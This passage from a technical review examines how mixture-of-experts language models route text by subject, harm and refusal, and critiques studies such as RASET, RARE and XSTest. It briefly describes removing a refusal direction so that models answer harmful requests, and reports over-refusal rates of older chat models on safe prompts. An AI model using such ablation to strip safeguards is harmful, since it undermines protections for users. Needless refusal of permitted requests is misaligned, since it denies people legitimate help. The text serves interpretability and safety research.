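In this formula, −*p* log *p* is small both when *p* is close to 1 and when it is close to 0, so an expert that contributes almost nothing can score higher than one that contributes much more. With natural logarithms, an expert that the router always chooses with a weight of 0.5 scores 0.65, while one that it always chooses with a weight of only 0.02 scores 0.92. An expert that is used heavily in every domain will also score highly in every domain, so a high score in one domain indicates a preference for that domain only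 if the expert scores lower in others. The paper's discussion also treats *low* scores as signs of specialisation, which is the reverse of what its definition implies.

To find driver experts, Hu and colleagues added a disturbance of fixed size to the router's scores and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If *P* is the original probability distribution over outputs and *Q* the disturbed one, the effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

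$$\sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

which is 0 when the predictions stay the same. The experts with the most influence were mainly in the middle layers. By both measures most of the active experts were neither domain nor driver experts, and some experts were both.

The researchers then raised or lowered the weights of each group of experts and measured the model's accuracy on three benchmarks. In EmotionLines, the model has to identify the emotion in lines of dialogue from a television series. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the researchers lowered the weights.

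| Benchmark | Experts weakened | Mixtral | DeepSeek-MoE | Qwen-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EmotionLines | Domain | 7.3 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| EmotionLines | Driver | 8.3 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
| GSM8K | Domain | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K | Driver | 4.9 | 8.8 | 6.1 |
| MMLU | Domain | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| MMLU | Driver | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

On emotions and maths, weakening the driver experts did more damage than weakening the domain experts in all three models. In Qwen-MoE on maths, it did more than seven times as much damage. So the experts selected most for a domain's text need not be the ones performance depends on most. On MMLU the differences were small, and in two of the models weakening the domain experts did slightly more damage.

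The paper reports that raising the weights improved accuracy by an average of 2.08% for domain experts and 3.00% for driver experts. In the maths results behind these averages, strengthening the domain experts gave exactly the same accuracy, to four decimal places, as strengthening the driver experts in each of the three models. Weakening the two groups gave very different results, so a copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

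The experiments also can't show that the experts are specific to a domain. Hu and colleagues' tables don't include how weakening the maths experts affects emotion recognition, or the effect of weakening randomly chosen experts. Without these figures, we can't rule out that the same changes would do similar damage on any task. The benchmarks differ in form as much as in subject, since one consists of scripted conversation and another of exam questions. MMLU also covers so many subjects that an expert for the whole benchmark could hardly be specific to one of them. The words associated with MMLU's driver experts included "what", "how" and "because", which suggests that these experts may respond to the wording of questions.

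### Why similar text reaches similar experts

Wang and colleagues offer an explanation of why domain preferences arise at all. Texts from the same domain tend to have similar hidden states, and the router, being linear, gives similar hidden states similar scores. For hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ and a router *P*, their bound on the difference in scores is

$$\lVert P h_i - P h_j \rVert \;\le\; \lVert P\Pi \rVert \,\lVert \Pi (h_i - h_j) \rVert \;+\; \lVert P(I - \Pi)(h_i - h_j) \rVert$$

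Here Π keeps only the directions in which the hidden states vary most, and ‖*P*Π‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a difference in those directions. The last term covers the other directions and is usually small. The distance between two tokens' scores is therefore at most a fixed multiple of the distance between their hidden states, plus that term.

In the earlier example with four experts, the fraud token had the hidden state (2, 1) and the banking token had (2, 0.8), which is 0.2 away. That router can multiply a distance by at most 1.87, so the two sets of scores can be at most 0.37 apart, and they are 0.30 apart. Tokens with similar scores usually go to the same experts, but if two experts are almost tied for the last place, a small difference in scores can change which one is chosen.

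To see whether this holds for whole passages, Wang and colleagues compared how the middle layers of five models processed 100 passages of general web text and 100 passages about maths. Passages with similar hidden states used similar experts, and passages from different collections tended to be less similar than passages from the same one. Together, these patterns would be enough to produce the differences between domains that earlier reports found.

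The account may also explain why the balancing method matters. Wang and colleagues treat each hidden state as the sum of a part common to all tokens and a part that varies. In a simplified setting, they prove that a penalty for uneven use of experts pushes the router to ignore the common part, because that part sends every token towards the same experts. If developers apply the penalty within single documents, the document's subject is presumably a large part of what its tokens have in common. The router should then learn to ignore the subject, which fits what DeepSeek's engineers saw.

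But several of their other findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that experts correspond to subjects as people define them. They took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 competition maths questions, ran them through three MoE models, and compared the experts that handled most of the tokens. Solutions to the same question by two different models shared only about 60% of these experts, roughly as many as one model's solutions to different questions. How a solution is written seems to affect routing as much as which question it answers. This is evidence against experts for particular maths problems, but weaker evidence against experts for maths in general, because every text compared was about maths.

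Wang and colleagues also gave the model Ling-mini pairs of requests, such as explaining a concept in plain words and explaining it mathematically. The model used nearly the same experts for both requests while processing them. Once it began to answer, its routing remained similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the routing on the prompt did not predict which. A researcher who tests for domains only on prompts could miss specialisation that appears when the model writes.

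In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, even unrelated prompts can activate the same experts. A hard exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon activated nearly the same ones while the model read them, but the patterns diverged as it generated an answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late layers are already preparing the fixed tokens that begin every reply. Removing the chat template reduced the effect, and they did not find a comparable one in ERNIE-4.5, which does not write out its reasoning. So if researchers find no domain preference in a late layer, their choice of layer may be the reason.

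### One domain per expert, or many unrelated ones

Text contains far more fine-grained subjects and patterns than a layer has experts, so most experts must handle several. Lasy and colleagues call these subjects and patterns *micro-domains*. Anatomy, diseases and surgical procedures, for instance, are micro-domains of medicine. The *domain specialisation hypothesis* is that each expert's micro-domains are similar and form one coherent domain. The *superposed specialisation hypothesis* is that each expert handles largely unrelated micro-domains.

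Lasy and colleagues favour the superposed hypothesis for two theoretical reasons. First, micro-domains that rarely occur in the same text can share an expert without interfering with each other, much as a neural network can use the same neurons for several rare concepts. Second, the penalty for using experts unevenly pushes the router to spread each document, and so each subject, over many experts.

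To test the hypotheses, they used SAE features as stand-ins for micro-domains. For each expert, they computed a margin, which is the expert's score minus the score it has to beat to be chosen. In the example with four experts, expert 2 scores 1 and has to beat 0.5, so its margin is 0.5. They then estimated how much each active feature adds to the margin, and ranked features by how much more they add on tokens that go to the expert than on other tokens. They assigned each feature to at most one expert and kept the top 20 per expert.

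They then grouped the features into about 50 clusters according to the meaning of their descriptions. If each expert had a single domain, its 20 features should all fall into one cluster. The average of about 11 that the first section gave for gpt-oss-20b was 11.3 in layer 20, and layer 15 of OLMoE averaged 10.8. The figure for chance comes from assigning features to clusters at random:

$$50 \times \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

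Descriptions of experts also suggest that a single expert can have unrelated roles. One description covered both medical conditions and electronic components, and another covered both herbs and instructions for a C compiler.

The exact numbers depend on several choices. The figure of 16.6 expected by chance assumes that all 50 clusters are the same size. If five of them held two-thirds of the features, that figure would be about 11, and the experts would be no more coherent than a random selection. Researchers could settle this by shuffling the chosen features among the experts many times and recounting.

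The prediction that each expert's features fall in a single cluster is also very strict. With 50 clusters for all kinds of text, a genuine medical expert might have features in one cluster for diseases, another for dosages and a third for the layout of patient records. Using fewer, broader clusters would lower the number of clusters per expert. Assigning each feature to only one expert may raise it, because two experts that both respond to several banking features have to divide them and fill the rest of their 20 places with other features.

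Counting clusters also ignores how the features are distributed among them. An expert with ten features in a finance cluster and ten others in separate clusters would occupy 11 clusters. The average in gpt-oss-20b is therefore compatible with experts that have one main subject and several minor functions. To distinguish this from an even mixture, we'd need to know the size of each expert's largest cluster. Even that would describe only part of what drives the routing, since predictions kept improving slowly beyond 50 features per expert.

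Lasy and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't rely on clusters. They repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about ten million tokens from 16 sources in the Pile, and computed each expert's preference for each source. Most preferences were close to 1. If each expert had specialised in a few sources, most would have been near 0 and a few very high. A few experts did have a strong preference for a source such as GitHub or arXiv. But a source isn't the same as a subject, and financial text could be spread across many of the 16.

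They also used their method, RouterInterp, to describe each expert based on its 45 most predictive features, and asked another language model to predict from the description when the router would choose the expert. In gpt-oss-20b, these descriptions scored 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.42 for descriptions based on whole passages that activated the expert, without SAE features. The gain suggests that listing an expert's separate roles captures something that a general summary misses, but a score of 0.49 leaves much of the routing unexplained.

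### What this means for the label "finance expert"

If experts typically have several unrelated roles, "finance expert" may be too simple a label for the expert in the fraud example. If it is as active on harmless questions about savings accounts as on requests for help with fraud, it isn't a harm detector. But it might still not be a topic detector, because an expert that is also active on text about herbs and the opening words of apologies is active on too much text unrelated to finance.

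Lasy and colleagues similarly argue that studies identifying experts for a language, a task or refusal can show that an expert takes part in something, but not that it does nothing else. An expert that often processes Spanish will usually process mostly other text, as the expert with a preference of 4 for finance did. So evidence that an expert responds to finance doesn't rule out that it is also a refusal component.

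## Holding the subject fixed while harmfulness or refusal changes

Tests on harmless financial text can show that the expert in the fraud example responds to finance, but it might also respond to harm. To separate the two, researchers have to vary them independently, which takes four sets of prompts: harmless and harmful requests about finance, and harmless and harmful requests about something else. Comparing fraud requests with recipes and travel plans uses only two of these sets, so the subject and the harmfulness change together.

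### The two-by-two design

Let $m_{F,1}$ be the expert's average routing share on harmful financial prompts and $m_{F,0}$ its average on harmless ones. Let $m_{O,1}$ and $m_{O,0}$ be the same averages for the other subject. (For an SAE feature, *m* would be the feature's average activity.) The subject effect is how much the share rises when the subject changes to finance, averaged over harmless and harmful prompts:

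$$S = \frac{(m_{F,0} - m_{O,0}) + (m_{F,1} - m_{O,1})}{2}$$

The harm effect is how much it rises when the request becomes harmful, averaged over the two subjects:

$$H = \frac{(m_{F,1} - m_{F,0}) + (m_{O,1} - m_{O,0})}{2}$$

The interaction is how much the effect of harm differs between the subjects:

$$I = (m_{F,1} - m_{F,0}) - (m_{O,1} - m_{O,0})$$

A topic detector for finance should have a large subject effect *S*, and a harm detector should have a large harm effect *H*, with the other two measures near zero in each case. The interaction *I* helps identify experts that respond only to fraud. If an expert has a share of *a* on harmful financial prompts and zero on the rest, then *S* and *H* both equal *a*/2 and *I* equals *a*. A researcher who computed only *H* might call this expert a harm detector, although it is inactive on every harmful request outside finance.

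The formulas also show what goes wrong in the usual comparison. If all the harmful prompts are about finance and none of the harmless ones are, the difference score is

$$m_{F,1} - m_{O,0} = S + H$$

so a score of 0.10 could come entirely from the subject, entirely from harm, or from any mixture. Real prompt sets are less extreme. If a fraction *q* of the harmful prompts and a fraction *r* of the harmless ones are about finance, and there is no interaction, the score is

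$$D = H + (q - r)\,S$$

Making *q* and *r* equal removes the subject effect without removing finance from either set. If harm and subject interact, the result is an average of the harm effects in the two subjects, weighted by how common each subject is, so it changes with the mix of prompts.

A harm detector responds to harm whatever the subject, so two subjects are too few to establish that a component is one. With more subjects, the researcher can compute $m_{s,1} - m_{s,0}$ for each subject *s* and publish every difference, since a single very large one could make the average large even if the rest were small.

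It's easy to end up with only two of the four cells without noticing. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that had a persona and a hidden instruction. Originally, the harmless instructions suited the persona and the harmful ones clashed with it, so harm and conflict always went together. The researchers then wrote instructions for the two missing cells and had judges rate all four without knowing which cell each instruction was meant for. Harmful instructions averaged 72.1 for harm when they clashed with the persona, but 22.7 when they suited it. The researchers concluded that their result supported their explanation but didn't settle it. Prompts about finance and weapons could be unbalanced in the same way. If the harmful financial requests are milder than the harmful weapons requests, a harm detector would respond less to them and appear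 to show an interaction between topic and harm. Blind ratings would reveal the imbalance.

### Building matched pairs

The simplest way to fill the cells is to match prompts by category. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) describes 481 harmful prompts in nine categories, and harmless prompts that the researchers wrote by hand on the same subjects. The harmless counterparts of hacking requests, for example, were about defensive security, network administration and authorised penetration testing. This roughly balances the subject, but the two sets can still differ in length, grammar and tone. One category, "miscellaneous", has no particular subject to match.

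A matched pair controls more, because the researcher changes only as much of a prompt as is needed to make it harmful or harmless. The people and things it mentions, the kind of request and the sentence structure stay the same. For the fraud example, one prompt might ask how to move money out of a mother's account without her knowing, and the other how to do it now that she has asked for help. Both are about family banking and share most of their words.

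Pairs also need fewer prompts. Suppose an expert's share varies between prompts with standard deviation σ, and that the shares on the two halves of a pair have correlation ρ. With *n* pairs, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

Unrelated prompts have a correlation of ρ = 0. If ρ is 0.75 within pairs, a set of pairs gives the same precision as a set of unrelated prompts four times as large. A shuffling test should swap the "harmful" and "harmless" labels only within pairs, because shuffling across the whole set would lose this added precision.

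Small edits can still change the subject. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a set of test prompts for chat models, uses minimal edits to turn safe questions into unsafe ones. One example contrasts killing a Python process, which means stopping a running program, with killing a person. The wording hardly changes, but the subject moves from computing to violence, and an expert specialised in software would respond to that difference. Raters should therefore judge whether the two prompts in each pair share a subject, as well as whether only one is harmful.

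If every harmful version contains "steal" or "without permission", a component that responds to those phrases will look like a harm detector. To avoid this, researchers can vary the edits, or state the purpose in an opening sentence and end both prompts with the same question. The second method lets them compare the routing on identical words, where any difference must come from the context. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses a related format for its evaluation set, pairing harmless and harmful prompts that share an anchor.

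### Harmless prompts with alarming words

Even good pairs tend to put the alarming words in the harmful prompt. XSTest helps because its 250 safe prompts use vocabulary similar to that of unsafe ones. They come in ten types, including words with a second, innocent meaning ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, violent verbs with harmless targets such as weeds, and questions about historical events. XSTest also includes 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. All the prompts are single-sentence questions, so responding to blunt commands does not help a component separate the safe prompts from the unsafe ones.

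Röttger and colleagues built the set to test behaviour, and some models of the time refused many of the safe prompts. Llama 2, Meta's open chat model, fully refused 38% of them with its original standing instructions and partly refused another 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that placed something violent in a harmless setting such as a video game. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts. Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to *lexical overfitting*, meaning that a model is too sensitive to particular words. The refusal rates are out of date, but researchers still use the prompts. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) scores the safe and unsafe prompts separately, to check that a model which refuses more harmful requests hasn't started refusing everything.

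If a component is as active on a question about killing weeds as on a harmful request, and inactive on gardening questions without violent words, it probably responds to the vocabulary. We shouldn't assume this result, because routing can depend on a word's meaning. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) used pairs of sentences that share a word, either in the same sense or in different senses. In every model tested, the sentences shared fewer experts when the senses differed, and the gap widened in intermediate layers.

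The reverse case is a harmful prompt with no alarming words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) measured how often a model refused prompts in a two-by-two design that crossed harm with alarming vocabulary, using 120 existing prompts per cell. Refusal depended mainly on harm, and alarming words had a smaller, separate effect. However, the harmful prompts all came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from XSTest and Alpaca, so the effect of harm may partly reflect differences in subject and style between those collections. The finding also concerns the model's replies, so a single expert in that model could still respond to alarming words rather than harm.

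Newer sets offer more prompts, though none was designed for testing components. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) extends the XSTest approach to 12 types, with 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, and adds a second set in which the context builds up over several turns. *RefusalBench* (2026) covers only biology, with 141 main prompts and a separate control group of 15 that a model should refuse. This fixes the subject at the broadest level, but an average over 15 prompts would be imprecise. The control prompts also lack any diagnostic or therapeutic purpose, so a component for medical language might be less active on them for that reason alone.

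### Paraphrases as a noise floor

Rewording a prompt changes its routing even if the meaning stays the same. To find out how much, researchers can paraphrase the harmless half of each pair and compare the original with the paraphrase. If *d* is the divergence in routing between two prompts, the part that rewording can't explain is

$$\Delta = \text{average } d(\text{harmless}, \text{harmful}) \;-\; \text{average } d(\text{harmless}, \text{paraphrase})$$

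The paraphrase should change about as many words as the harmful edit does, in about the same places. Otherwise the floor will be too low or too high.

Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026) give some idea of the size of the floor in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*. They had a Qwen3.5 model write the same sorting function hundreds of times and grouped the programs that compiled to identical instructions. Within a group, nearly all the differences were comments and blank lines. The model has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. At corresponding positions where two programs contained the same token, the two sets of eight had a Jaccard similarity (the number of experts in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.649, or about 6.3 shared experts. Where the tokens differed, the similarity was 0.179, or about 2.4 shared experts. Two sets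 of eight chosen at random would share 0.25 experts on average.

Two prompts that share most of their words will share many experts for that reason alone. Even so, small differences in the surrounding text changed more than one in five of the experts used for the same word in programs that do the same thing. These figures come from one model and one programming task, so they can't replace a floor measured on the prompts in question.

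A researcher can also split one prompt set in half and compare the halves. *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation* (2026) did this with text in a single language and found that the experts for the two halves overlapped by 0.95. The closest pair of languages, Spanish and French, overlapped by 0.741, against a practical maximum of 0.95. Splitting a set measures the noise in its average, while paraphrasing measures the effect of wording on individual prompts.

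At the other end of the scale is chance. If $p_e$ is the probability that a token uses expert *e*, two unrelated tokens will share on average

$$\sum_e p_e^2$$

experts. This is higher than it would be if all experts were equally popular. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) measured eight models and found that popularity alone would give neighbouring tokens an average overlap of 10.5%. The actual figure was 35.1%. As *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) points out, the baseline also depends on how many experts a model has and how many it uses per token. Two random sets of eight experts share two on average if there are 32 to choose from, but only half an expert if there are 128.

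### Three comparisons of routing

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt so far to hold the subject fixed in MoE models, in an appendix to *RASET*. They asked whether an aligned model refuses by sending harmful requests to different experts, or whether the experts for the subject handle harmful and harmless requests alike. They made three comparisons and concluded that routing depends primarily on the topic.

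They used two measures. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the router's weights at the same token position in two texts, averaged over tokens and layers. For the other, they added up each expert's weight over all the tokens, took the eight highest experts in each layer, and counted how many of the eight the two texts had in common:

$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left| E_l(x) \cap E_l(x') \right|$$

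Here *L* is the number of layers and $E_l(x)$ is the set of eight leading experts for text *x* in layer *l*. An overlap of 8 means that the two texts have the same leading experts in every layer.

**Refusing and complying with the same prompt.** For each harmful prompt, Zhang and colleagues took one continuation that refuses and one that complies. They fed both through the model (teacher forcing) and recorded the routing on the continuation's tokens. As a control, they compared refusals of two different harmful prompts.

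| Model | Overlap: refusal and compliance, same prompt | Divergence: refusal and compliance, same prompt | Overlap: refusals, different prompts | Divergence: refusals, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 7.92 | 0.0434 | 5.34 | 0.2466 |
| Qwen3 | 7.18 | 0.0135 | 6.71 | 0.3491 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7.84 | 0.0054 | 5.79 | 0.0309 |

In all three models, changing the prompt changed the routing more than switching the reply from refusal to compliance did. In Qwen3, though, switching the reply had nearly two-thirds as much effect, replacing an average of 0.82 of the eight experts per layer, compared with 1.29 for changing the prompt.

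The researchers put a fixed prefix, meant to make the model refuse, in front of harmless coding and translation tasks. According to *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, the coding tasks came from the benchmark HumanEval and the translation tasks were between Cherokee and English. Adding the prefix produced a divergence of 0.0098 for coding and 0.0346 for translation. The divergence between coding and translation tasks that both had the prefix was 0.3379, and the overlap fell to 2.93 experts out of eight.

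**Changing the intent of a prompt.** The last comparison used matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In one pair, the harmful prompt was a request for ways to steal an identity, and the harmless one was a request for ways to obtain a legal identity. The divergence within matched pairs averaged 0.1006, compared with 0.2362 between random pairs of harmful prompts and 0.2282 between random pairs of harmless ones.

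*RARE* also shows how much an unmatched comparison can mislead. Harmful requests diverged from coding tasks by 0.5217 and from translation tasks by 0.7072, five to seven times the divergence within the matched pairs. Most of the difference between harmful requests and arbitrary harmless ones in these routers evidently comes from something other than harm. *RARE* otherwise repeats the earlier paper's results, so it isn't an independent replication.

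### Whether the comparisons show that routing follows the subject

Zhang and colleagues read the third comparison as evidence that intent matters less than topic. But their matched pairs share a sentence template as well as a subject, while the random pairs generally share neither. Hayashi and colleagues' results suggest that having the same words in the same positions, as when two prompts both begin "Give step-by-step instructions for how to", would by itself make the prompts' routing much more alike. A fairer control would keep the template and the harmfulness fixed and change only the subject, for example by comparing a request for instructions on stealing an identity with one for instructions on making a weapon. If those prompts also diverged by about 0.23, the conclusion would be much stronger.

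There is also no paraphrase baseline, so we can't tell how much of the 0.1006 is due to intent. If harmless paraphrases diverged by 0.10, changing the intent would have had no measurable effect. If they diverged by 0.02, paraphrasing would leave most of the figure unexplained, and it would be hard to call small. Changing a few words moved the routing more than 40% as far as switching to a different request.

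Some of the rewrites also change the subject. Advice on deceiving a boss became advice on getting a good job, and a question about breaking up a marriage became one about courting a girl. These changes probably raised the matched divergence, which strengthens the conclusion that intent has little effect. Comparing tokens by position probably raised it too, because when an edit changes the length of a prompt, every later word lines up with a different word in the other version. (Hayashi and colleagues avoided this by aligning their programs before comparing them.) The shared template has the opposite effect, and the published averages don't show which error is larger. *RASET* lists only seven pairs, too few to average out such problems.

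The comparison with the refusal prefix has a similar weakness. When measuring the effect of the prefix, Zhang and colleagues counted only the tokens of the original task, which are identical in both versions. When comparing tasks with each other, they changed the subject, vocabulary and layout together, and added a second language. The gap between 0.01 and 0.34 is therefore partly due to the difference in wording. The appendix doesn't report how often the prefix made the models refuse. Even if it always did, the tokens of the task may be the wrong place to look, since Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states cluster by refusal at the very end of the input.

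Teacher forcing on a single harmful prompt avoids most of these objections because the prompt is the same both times, but its result is the hardest to reconcile with other work. A refusal and a compliant answer have few words in common, and in Hayashi and colleagues' experiment different words at corresponding positions shared only about 2.4 of eight experts. Refusals of different prompts tend to repeat the same stock phrases. One would expect wording to make the refusals more alike and the opposite replies less alike, but in Qwen3 the divergence was 0.0135 between opposite replies and 0.3491 between refusals. Perhaps the prompt very strongly influences how the model routes its reply. An error could also produce this pattern, since counting any tokens of the shared prompt would automatically make the opposite replies look alike. The paper specifies that only the continuation counted, but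 it would be worth repeating the experiment and publishing the routing token by token.

Anyone repeating it should also check which weights go into the divergence. *RASET* describes normalised routing weights, while *RARE* describes probabilities over all the experts in a layer. In gpt-oss-20b, the two would give very different results. Marbut and colleagues found that the four experts chosen for a token together hold only 15% of the router's total probability, compared with 12.5% if it were spread evenly over all 32 experts. A divergence calculated from all the probabilities would therefore be only about 0.002 even if all four chosen experts were replaced by four others. Zhang and colleagues' figure for refusals of different prompts was 0.2466, so they probably used the weights of the chosen experts alone.

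### What an average over all experts can hide

Suppose that these problems turned out not to matter, and that the averages were exactly right. They could still conceal a few experts whose use changes completely. Qwen3 has 48 layers, and an overlap of 7.18 out of 8 leaves 0.82 places per layer that differ between refusing and complying:

$$(8 - 7.18) \times 48 \approx 39$$

When the model refuses instead of complying, about 39 places among the leading experts go to different experts. *SAFEX* reports that switching off 12 experts made a closely related Qwen3 model refuse noticeably less often. If all 12 dropped out of the leading eight whenever the model complied, they would account for less than a third of the changes, and the overlap between refusing and complying would still look high.

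The same calculation gives fewer changes in the other two models. An overlap of 7.92 across gpt-oss's 24 layers amounts to about two changed places, and DeepSeek-V2's 7.84 across 27 layers to about four. Even so few experts could matter. An expert can also matter without entering or leaving the top eight: its weight may double while it stays there, or it may never rank that high. Fayyaz and colleagues found experts whose selection rate differed by about 0.6 between refusals and unsafe answers to the same question, and these averages would be compatible with a handful of such experts.

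Most of the 39 changes may be noise, of course, from experts that are nearly tied for eighth place. An average overlap doesn't show whether the same experts change each time, but the underlying data would. For each expert, a researcher could count the prompts on which it is among the leading eight for the refusal but not for the compliant answer, and the prompts on which the reverse is true. Noise should push an expert in both directions about equally often. If an expert changed places on 20 independent prompts and always in the same direction, the odds against this happening by chance would be about 500,000 to 1, which is convincing even with 6,144 experts to choose from. (It might still be an expert for apologies.)

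Marbut and colleagues found some evidence that a few experts in gpt-oss-20b respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Most experts were the router's first choice about equally often on both, but a small number differed strongly. These experts could be topic detectors, because the prompts were not matched by subject. The contrast also faded when the researchers counted all four chosen experts, which have nearly equal weights. Nobody seems to have published this difference for each expert separately on pairs matched by subject, with paraphrases for comparison.

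Zhang and colleagues' results are therefore evidence against a separate refusal route, in which a model would send the requests it refuses to a largely different set of experts. Such a route should have produced low overlaps between refusing and complying, but the overlaps were high in all three models. The results are not evidence against a few safety experts within the ordinary route, and *RARE* acknowledges that its comparisons "do not exclude behavior-associated experts".

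The rest of *RASET* shows that a model's refusals can change while its routing stays nearly the same. An expert may therefore contribute to refusal through what it computes, even if the router selects it equally often for harmful and harmless requests. A two-by-two design based on routing shares would show no harm effect for such an expert. To find it, researchers would have to apply the design to the expert's output or to SAE features.

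## Telling recognition of harm from production of refusal

Suppose the expert in the fraud example passes the tests of the last section. It is more active on requests for help with fraud than on matched questions about honest banking, and it also separates harmful from harmless requests in medicine and computer security. The expert could be a harm detector, or it could become active whenever the model is about to refuse. Either kind of expert would pass these tests, because models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones.

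### Requests that separate harm from refusal

Harmful requests that the model answers, and harmless ones that it refuses, can show which explanation is right.

| Request | Harm detector | Expert that follows refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | Active | Active |
| Harmless, answered | Inactive | Inactive |
| Harmful, answered | Active | Inactive |
| Harmless, refused | Inactive | Active |

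An expert that follows refusal isn't necessarily a refusal component, since it might only help to word the apology.

Matched pairs can't replace these exceptional cases. Suppose an expert's routing share is higher by δ whenever the model refuses, and that harm makes no other difference. If the model refuses a fraction $r_1$ of the harmful prompts and $r_0$ of the harmless ones, the harm effect measured on the pairs is

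$$\delta\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

Qwen2, one of the three chat models that Zhao and colleagues examined, refused 98% of harmful AdvBench prompts. If it also refused 2% of harmless prompts, the measured effect would be 0.96δ, and the expert would look almost exactly like a harm detector.

With enough exceptions, researchers can estimate both effects together by fitting

$$a_e(p) = \alpha_s + \beta_H\,\text{harm}(p) + \beta_R\,\text{refusal}(p)$$

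Here $a_e(p)$ is the expert's share on prompt *p*, $\alpha_s$ allows for the prompt's subject, and the variables for harm and refusal are each 1 or 0. A harm detector should have a large $\beta_H$ and a $\beta_R$ near zero. The estimates become less precise as exceptions (harmful prompts the model answers and harmless prompts it refuses) become rarer. If 2% of the prompts in each half are exceptions, harm and refusal have a correlation of 0.96, and reaching the same precision takes about 13 times as many prompts (1/(1 − 0.96²)) as it would if they were uncorrelated.

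The exceptions are also unlikely to be typical, because a model probably answers milder harmful requests more often. A harm detector would be less active on those requests, so its activity would appear to track refusal. Blind ratings of harmfulness would let researchers compare refused and answered requests that are equally harmful. Sampling many replies to the same prompt doesn't solve the problem if researchers measure activity on the prompt tokens, because the model processes the prompt in the same way whichever reply follows. But the fraction of replies that are refusals measures the model's tendency to refuse more finely than a single yes or no.

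### From one refusal direction to two

Early work on refusal did not separate it from the recognition of harm. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's hidden states over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. According to Zhao and colleagues, removing this direction from a model led it to answer harmful requests without losing general ability. Other researchers found that strengthening such a direction made models refuse even harmless requests.

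These interventions show that the direction affects refusal, but not what it represents. It comes from the same unmatched comparison as the difference scores for experts, so it could represent any mixture of harm, refusal and subject matter. Zhao and colleagues point out that later papers often assumed that it represented harm and that removing it made the model represent the request as harmless.

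They used the exceptional cases to test this. For each model, they averaged the hidden states of refused harmful requests and of answered harmless ones, giving $\mu_{RH}$ and $\mu_{AH}$. They then scored other requests by which average their hidden state *h* was closer to:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{RH}) - \cos(h, \mu_{AH})$$

The cosine measures how closely the directions of two vectors match, on a scale from −1 to 1. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered had positive scores on average, and harmless requests that it refused had negative ones. At the last token of the chat template, the signs were reversed. These results are the evidence for the two kinds of clustering mentioned in the first section.

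The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, and many contain alarming words, so vocabulary alone can't explain why they scored as harmless. Their subjects might explain it, since a question about killing a Python process is closer in subject to the ordinary harmless requests, which came from Alpaca, than to the harmful requests in AdvBench.

The results also vary a good deal around the averages. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies a request by the sign of its average score across layers at the end of the instruction. The table shows the percentage of exceptional requests that the detector classified correctly.

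| Model | Harmful, answered | Harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 93.9 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 | 59.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2 | 54.6 | 91.6 |

For both Llama 3 and Qwen2, more than 40% of the harmful requests that the model answered were scored as harmless. The model may have answered these because it didn't detect the harm, in which case they are weak evidence about whether recognising harm is separate from refusing.

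To test cause and effect, the researchers took one direction for harm from the end of the instruction and another for refusal from the end of the template. In Llama 2 the cosine between them was only about 0.1. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so these two are slightly related. Adding the harm direction to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harm direction was much less effective in the other two models. Refusals can't distinguish the two directions, because making a model register harm should also make it refuse.

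One experiment used a task in which recognising harm and refusing call for opposite answers. Each request was followed by a question asking whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". On harmless requests, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harm direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not.

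A direction that only produced the wording of refusals would be unlikely to produce "Certainly" here and refusals elsewhere, so this is good evidence that the two directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the harm direction represents harm. If adding that direction made the model treat a request as being about weapons, for example, the model would still refuse the request and answer that it could cause harm. Ruling this out would require a direction computed from pairs matched by subject.

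Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm score on those requests barely changed. This fits the idea that models can still recognise harm after they stop refusing. However, they mention a similar result for the refusal representation. This is puzzling because a measure that follows refusal should have fallen when the models refused less.

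### Features shared by all categories of harm

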